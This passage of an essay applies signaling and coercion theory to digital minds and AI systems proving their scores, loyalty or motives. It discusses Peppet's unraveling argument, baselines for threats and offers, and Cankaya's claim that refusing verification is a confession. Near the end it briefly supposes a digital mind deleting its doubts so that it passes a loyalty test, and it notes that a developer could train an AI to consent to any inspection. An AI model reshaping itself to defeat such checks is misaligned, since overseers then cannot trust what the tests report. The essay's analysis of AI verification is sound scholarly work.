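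Nine in ten minds would gain from this increase in the pass mark, and most would gain from the next one too, so a majority would have reason to vote for both. The minds that lose from this increase would have reason to keep their old certificates. A mind that shows it passed at 0.5, but has no certificate at 0.6, has a score between the two, so the firm should pay it 0.55. It recovers most of the pay it lost by revealing its score to within a tenth. Once the losers do this, pay for the minds below 0.5 falls back to 0.25.

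Minds that choose their own tests might instead set the pass mark too low. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) considers sellers who don't know their quality, choose a test privately and can hide a bad result by claiming that the test gave no result. If the test works for only nine minds in ten, the minds would choose a pass mark of about 0.24. This equals what the firm pays for a mind that stays silent, which is the same amount as when nine minds in ten could prove their exact scores.

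A regulator who wanted the firm to be as well informed as possible would choose a pass mark of about 0.54. The easier test is misleading because it groups minds that score 0.25 with the others that pass, when they are much more like minds with no certificate. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a monopoly certifier also sets a higher pass mark than sellers would, and that its fee keeps some sellers from taking the test. Their result differs from Lizzeri's because a missing certificate is less damning when some sellers have an innocent reason for lacking one.

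Choosing an easy test can suggest low quality. DeMarzo and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which sellers who already have good news about their quality choose harder tests to set themselves apart. A mind that expected to do well might likewise ask for a pass mark of 0.8, and the firm would then infer that a mind asking for 0.3 probably expected to do worse.

Wherever the pass mark is, minds just below it lose the most. No test can reliably tell a score of 0.49 from one of 0.51, but the certificate separates them as sharply as it separates 0 from 1. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and proving an exact score lowers a mind's payoff by 0.1. A mind that scores 0.51 shows its certificate, reveals nothing more and gets 0.60. A mind that scores 0.49 would get only 0.10 by staying silent, so it proves its exact score, gives up its privacy and ends up with 0.39.

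## Is a proof still voluntary if refusing it is penalized?

The mind that scored 0.49 gave up its privacy by proving its exact score in exchange for better pay. Nobody forced it to, and a lawyer would probably call that consent.

Judge Richard Posner expected most privacy to disappear this way. In the passage Peppet uses as his article's epigraph, Posner wrote that people would surrender their privacy "voluntarily", in quotation marks, and that legal protection would then be futile. He allowed for exceptions where disclosure is burdensome for some unrelated reason or where the evidence is easy to fake. Peppet thinks the expense of checking a stranger's claims protected people for decades, and that cheap digital verification is ending this protection.

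American lawyers mostly define privacy as control over information about yourself, and most reformers want to give people more of it. Peppet argues that when people can easily prove facts about themselves, "that control is itself the undoing of their privacy." A firm gains nothing by asking an applicant to open a file that the applicant cannot open. Once the applicant can open it, the firm can ask and notice who refuses.

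### A file you keep on yourself

Peppet imagines that each person will eventually have a "personal prospectus", a digital collection of verified facts from their bank, doctors, schools, former employers, tax office and health monitors. The person could share any part of it with a click. Peppet contrasts the prospectus with what Solove calls the digital dossier, the data that companies gather about people without their involvement.

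The prospectus has several advantages over dossiers, which are unreliable. Peppet cites a finding that a quarter of credit reports contain serious errors. Each entry in a prospectus links back to its source, so a landlord can be confident that it describes the right John Smith. John can also see what it contains, including his traffic violations and the community service he did to clear his record. Landlords and lenders would still discriminate, but more accurately, which Peppet distinguishes from discriminating more justly.

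A mind that could prove its motives could offer firms unusually strong evidence about itself, and privacy rules based on consent wouldn't stop firms from asking for that evidence.

In the iris-scanning plan for León, the city forced convicted criminals to enroll, while people who joined for convenience chose freely. The company's executive said that opting out flags a person. It is harder to say whether someone who joined only to avoid that flag chose freely.

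### Threats and offers

Philosophers usually treat such cases as questions about coercion. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical force, such as imprisonment, from arranging someone's options so that they must act to avoid harm, as a robber does with "your money or your life". A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Many theorists think only threats coerce.

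Whether a penalty makes someone worse off depends on what their situation is compared with. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, called this point of comparison the baseline. It can be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen.

Suppose a firm turns away every mind that won't prove its loyalty. If firms have been hiring without proof, the demand is a threat, because it makes refusers worse off than they would normally be. Ten years later, when no firm hires without proof, the same demand is an offer, because refusers would normally be turned away anyway. So the demand would become less coercive as it became harder to escape, which can't be right.

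Harry Frankfurt also objected to this baseline. In his example, described in the lecture handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a merchant raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. A firm that stops hiring silent minds seems much like this merchant. Frankfurt would compare the proposal with how things would stand if the proposer were not involved. Without the firm, the mind wouldn't have this job, so the firm is making an offer.

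With a moral baseline, the answer depends on whether the mind has a right to a job, or at least to fair consideration, without an inspection. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Demanding proof of loyalty from someone who will hold clients' keys is closer to the demand about duties, while demanding proof of religious belief from a warehouse packer is closer to the demand for sex. That seems sensible, but it can't help us decide whether mental privacy is a right, because we have to settle that before we can say who is being coerced. A statute like the polygraph law can settle it by creating the right.

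Nozick's rule was to use the baseline that the recipient prefers. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some act. The slave would prefer the morally required course, in which nobody beats him, so the proposal is a threat. By this rule, the same demand from the firm may be a threat to the mind with 25, which would rather not be tested, and an offer to the mind with 100, which likes the test.

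### When other people make refusal expensive

Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. In David Zimmerman's example, as Kiener summarizes it, someone offers a badly paid job while preventing the other person from looking for work elsewhere. The firm hasn't done this. The better minds put silent minds at a disadvantage by proving their own scores, but they haven't offered the mind that scored 25 anything. So Zimmerman would find no coercer here, unless the firms had agreed to hire nobody without proof, or had paid a few good minds to disclose in order to force the rest to follow.

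Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill, but Feinberg considered the offer coercive because the mother has no acceptable alternative. By this standard, whether a proof is voluntary depends on how bad refusal is. An em that rents the hardware it runs on can easily refuse if one employer in ten demands proof. If all ten do, an em that refuses may stop running when its savings are gone, even though each employer's demand is the same as in the first case.

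This is the best case for calling the proof coerced. Consent is meant to let someone prevent an inspection, and the em no longer has a practical way to do that. In a Jotwell review of Peppet's article, Frank Pasquale (2012) argues that competition makes the result much the same as if employers could demand the information. The firms could accept a deposit or insurance against betrayal instead of the proof, but they choose not to.

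The case against calling these proofs coerced is that it is hard to find a coercer in an unraveled market. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes theories that focus on how the coerced person's situation changes from theories that focus on the coercer, and this argument relies on the second kind. Each mind has told the truth about itself, and the firm pays each mind what it expects that mind to be worth. When a faster courier enters the trade, the slower ones lose work, but nobody has coerced them. And if the mind that scored 25 is a victim because the others proved their scores, protecting it means stopping the mind that scored 100 from telling the truth to a firm that wants to hear it.

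Kiener describes a distinction by Michael Garnett that seems to fit better than either side's answer. Coercion can mean that one person wrongs another, or that someone's situation is so constrained that they have to accept a dire offer, which is bad for them whether or not anyone has wronged them. Unraveling can easily put a mind in the second situation without anyone wronging it. A firm that inspects a mind with this kind of consent isn't intruding, but a legislator can't treat that consent as evidence that the mind is content with the arrangement.

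How much pressure is too much also depends on what the consent is supposed to justify. Kiener notes that a threat to break someone's windows may be wrongful but still not excuse that person for killing to avoid it. If an applicant's proof exposed a former client's secrets, the fear of losing one job would be a poor excuse for revealing them.

A direct penalty for refusing is easier to judge than a firm's decision to withhold a job. In *Burnett v. Municipality of Anchorage* (1986), three Alaskan drivers peacefully refused a breath test, and the authorities charged them with the refusal as well as with drunk driving. Alaska relied on what it called implied consent, the idea that anyone who drives has already agreed to the test. If every employer required a loyalty proof, employers could similarly argue that anyone who looks for work has already agreed to provide one.

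Most theorists also say that a person has been coerced only if they give in to the pressure. On this view, a mind that refuses every proof and never finds work has not been coerced, although it has lost more than the minds that gave in.

Pasquale suggests guaranteeing everyone a social minimum, so that neither disclosing nor failing to disclose can ruin them. If every mind received $20 a day whether or not it worked, the mind with 25 would still lose its $25 wage by refusing, but it would survive. Feinberg's argument would then be much weaker.

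### Who pays for silence

Reducing the penalty for silence also has drawbacks. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1980, in a passage Peppet quotes, that when it is hard to tell people apart, good and bad risks get the same terms, so income moves from the good ones to the bad ones. He added that it also becomes a little easier to embezzle money or neglect one's duties. When all five minds are silent, $75 a day moves from the two best to the two worst. The mind with 25 may only want to be left alone, but the extra income it gets by staying silent comes from the minds with 75 and 100.

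Silence also weakens the incentive to become trustworthy. Suppose the mind with a score of 25 could raise it to 75 by giving up side deals worth $20 a day. If it can prove the new score, its pay rises by $50, so it gives up the deals. If everyone is silent, its improvement raises the average, and therefore its pay, by only $10, so it keeps the deals.

Proof has benefits beyond wages. It helps a firm give its clients' keys to the right mind, and a narrow proof of strength would have prevented the war between the two countries. If very capable AI systems could prove to each other that neither was preparing an attack, the benefit might be far larger.

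But disclosure also harms the minds that are still silent. When the mind with 100 proves its score, it gains $50, and the other four lose $12.50 each. When the mind with 75 follows, the remaining three lose another $12.50 each, and so on. Every gain from disclosure in this example is somebody else's loss. Peppet notes that Randal Picker calls such effects "privacy externalities". The lost money is perhaps no worse than what the slower couriers lose. But the mind with 50 ends up with its original wage and without its privacy, and neither Stigler's argument nor the firm's accounts include the lost privacy.

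People might also start to shape their thoughts for the test. Peppet argues that open monitoring has an advantage over secret data collection because drivers who know about the device drive more carefully. With thoughts, the benefit is less clear. An accountant who has to renew a loyalty proof every month would have a reason not to think too hard about odd payments. If they turned out to be fraud, the accountant might want to report it, which the test might classify as a plan to betray the firm. The accountant would stay loyal but do the job less well. The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that people need some insulation from scrutiny to develop a self of their own, and this kind of self-censorship is probably part of what she had in mind.

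People are bad at avoiding their own thoughts, but a digital mind might be able to delete its doubts before a test for them. It would then pass honestly, because it would no longer have those doubts.

### "Refusal is a confession"

Naci Cankaya's LessWrong essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* (2026) argues that if a check demonstrably reveals nothing that a machine has a legitimate reason to withhold, then "its refusal to submit to that verification is a confession." Cankaya counts AI systems, companies and governments as machines, but exempts people because they have privacy rights and machines don't.

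One example is a cloud provider that says it doesn't train AI on its customers' data. A purpose-built device could examine the training data and report only whether this is true. Another example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its rival Kraken already used a method that let each customer check that the exchange had counted their balance, without seeing anyone else's. FTX didn't use it, and when it collapsed in 2022, it had spent billions of dollars of its customers' deposits.

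The argument repeats the skeptical inference and adds the strong claim that engineers have removed every excuse for refusing. Cankaya admits that it can be difficult to show that the secrets are protected. One reader replied that the data in the cloud example, and in a similar one about government surveillance, is far too large for a practical zero-knowledge proof. Another pointed out that a sufficiently cautious organization will see any outside access as a risk. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people discussed how to keep such checks from giving attackers new ways in. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, reports that the tools still weren't ready to deploy in December 2026. So an AI company's refusal of a check today is only weak evidence that it has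 something to hide, though Cankaya would treat a refusal to help build the tools as a warning sign.

The FTX case also looks clearer in hindsight. Most large exchanges published no such proof before the collapse, and most of them were not hiding a shortfall as large as FTX's. Treating every missing proof as evidence of one would have identified FTX but also wrongly implicated many other exchanges.

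The claim that machines have no privacy rights is plausible for companies and governments. They have no inner lives to expose, though their files do contain private facts about employees and customers, and they often have great power over the people who want to check them. The claim is also plausible for an AI system that has no experiences or interests of its own.

But an em runs on a machine too, and it may think and feel much as the person it copies did. If people are exempt because of what their inner lives are like, the em should be exempt too. If the reason is that they have so little power, a poor em is exempt and a billionaire perhaps isn't.

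An AI system could have moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, without having a right to privacy. Most people think mice have some moral status, but hardly anyone thinks a camera in a mouse's cage violates its privacy. To have that right, the system would need some further interest, such as caring who knows its thoughts or needing room to form its own judgments. Lavazza and Giorgi (2023), in *Privacy and mental integrity as one concept and one right*, base such a right on three features of the human mind: its thoughts are about things, it has a first-person perspective, and it can work out its own moral principles. They believe the first feature distinguishes human minds from artificial systems, as far as we know. An AI system with all three features would have a claim to privacy on the same grounds.

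This claim might not be decisive. Governments quarantine people who have done nothing wrong when a disease is dangerous enough, and a very capable AI system with unknown motives could be dangerous too. In that case, the danger justifies the inspection, and the inspectors shouldn't pretend that the system agreed to it or that its refusal proved its guilt. They should also be wary of its agreement, since a developer could train it to consent to any inspection.

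### Choice, secrecy and judgment

Suppose a law required every mind to prove only that it has no plan to betray its employer. How much privacy the minds would lose depends on how we define privacy.

If privacy means choosing what to disclose, the minds lose all of it on this question, even the loyal ones that would happily have given the proof. They lose very little if privacy means secrecy, because the firm learns only one fact and whatever follows from it.

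Privacy can also mean freedom from unfair judgment. Peppet quotes Jeffrey Rosen, who argued that privacy protects people from being judged out of context by others who mistake a part of them for the whole. A narrow proof can help, as drug tests helped workers whom employers wrongly suspected. But it can also lead to unfair judgment, because a mind that would report its employer's crimes fails the test and the firm sees the failure without the reason. John Smith could include his community service in his prospectus, but a yes-or-no answer leaves out such context. The mind could correct the impression only by revealing more about itself, which would give up some of the secrecy that the narrow proof protected.

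Lavazza and Giorgi describe a case where losing a single secret is terrible. Religious extremists force a prisoner to convert, then scan the prisoner's brain to find out only whether the conversion is sincere. One definition of mental integrity that Lavazza and Giorgi draw on would forbid the scan, because it rules out reading a person's mental states without consent in order to influence that person.

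Suppose the only employer in a town hires only sincere believers, and anyone may decline the scan. A resident who needs the work signs the consent form. If a signature is enough for consent, the employer hasn't violated the resident's mental integrity, even though it learns what the extremists wanted to know.
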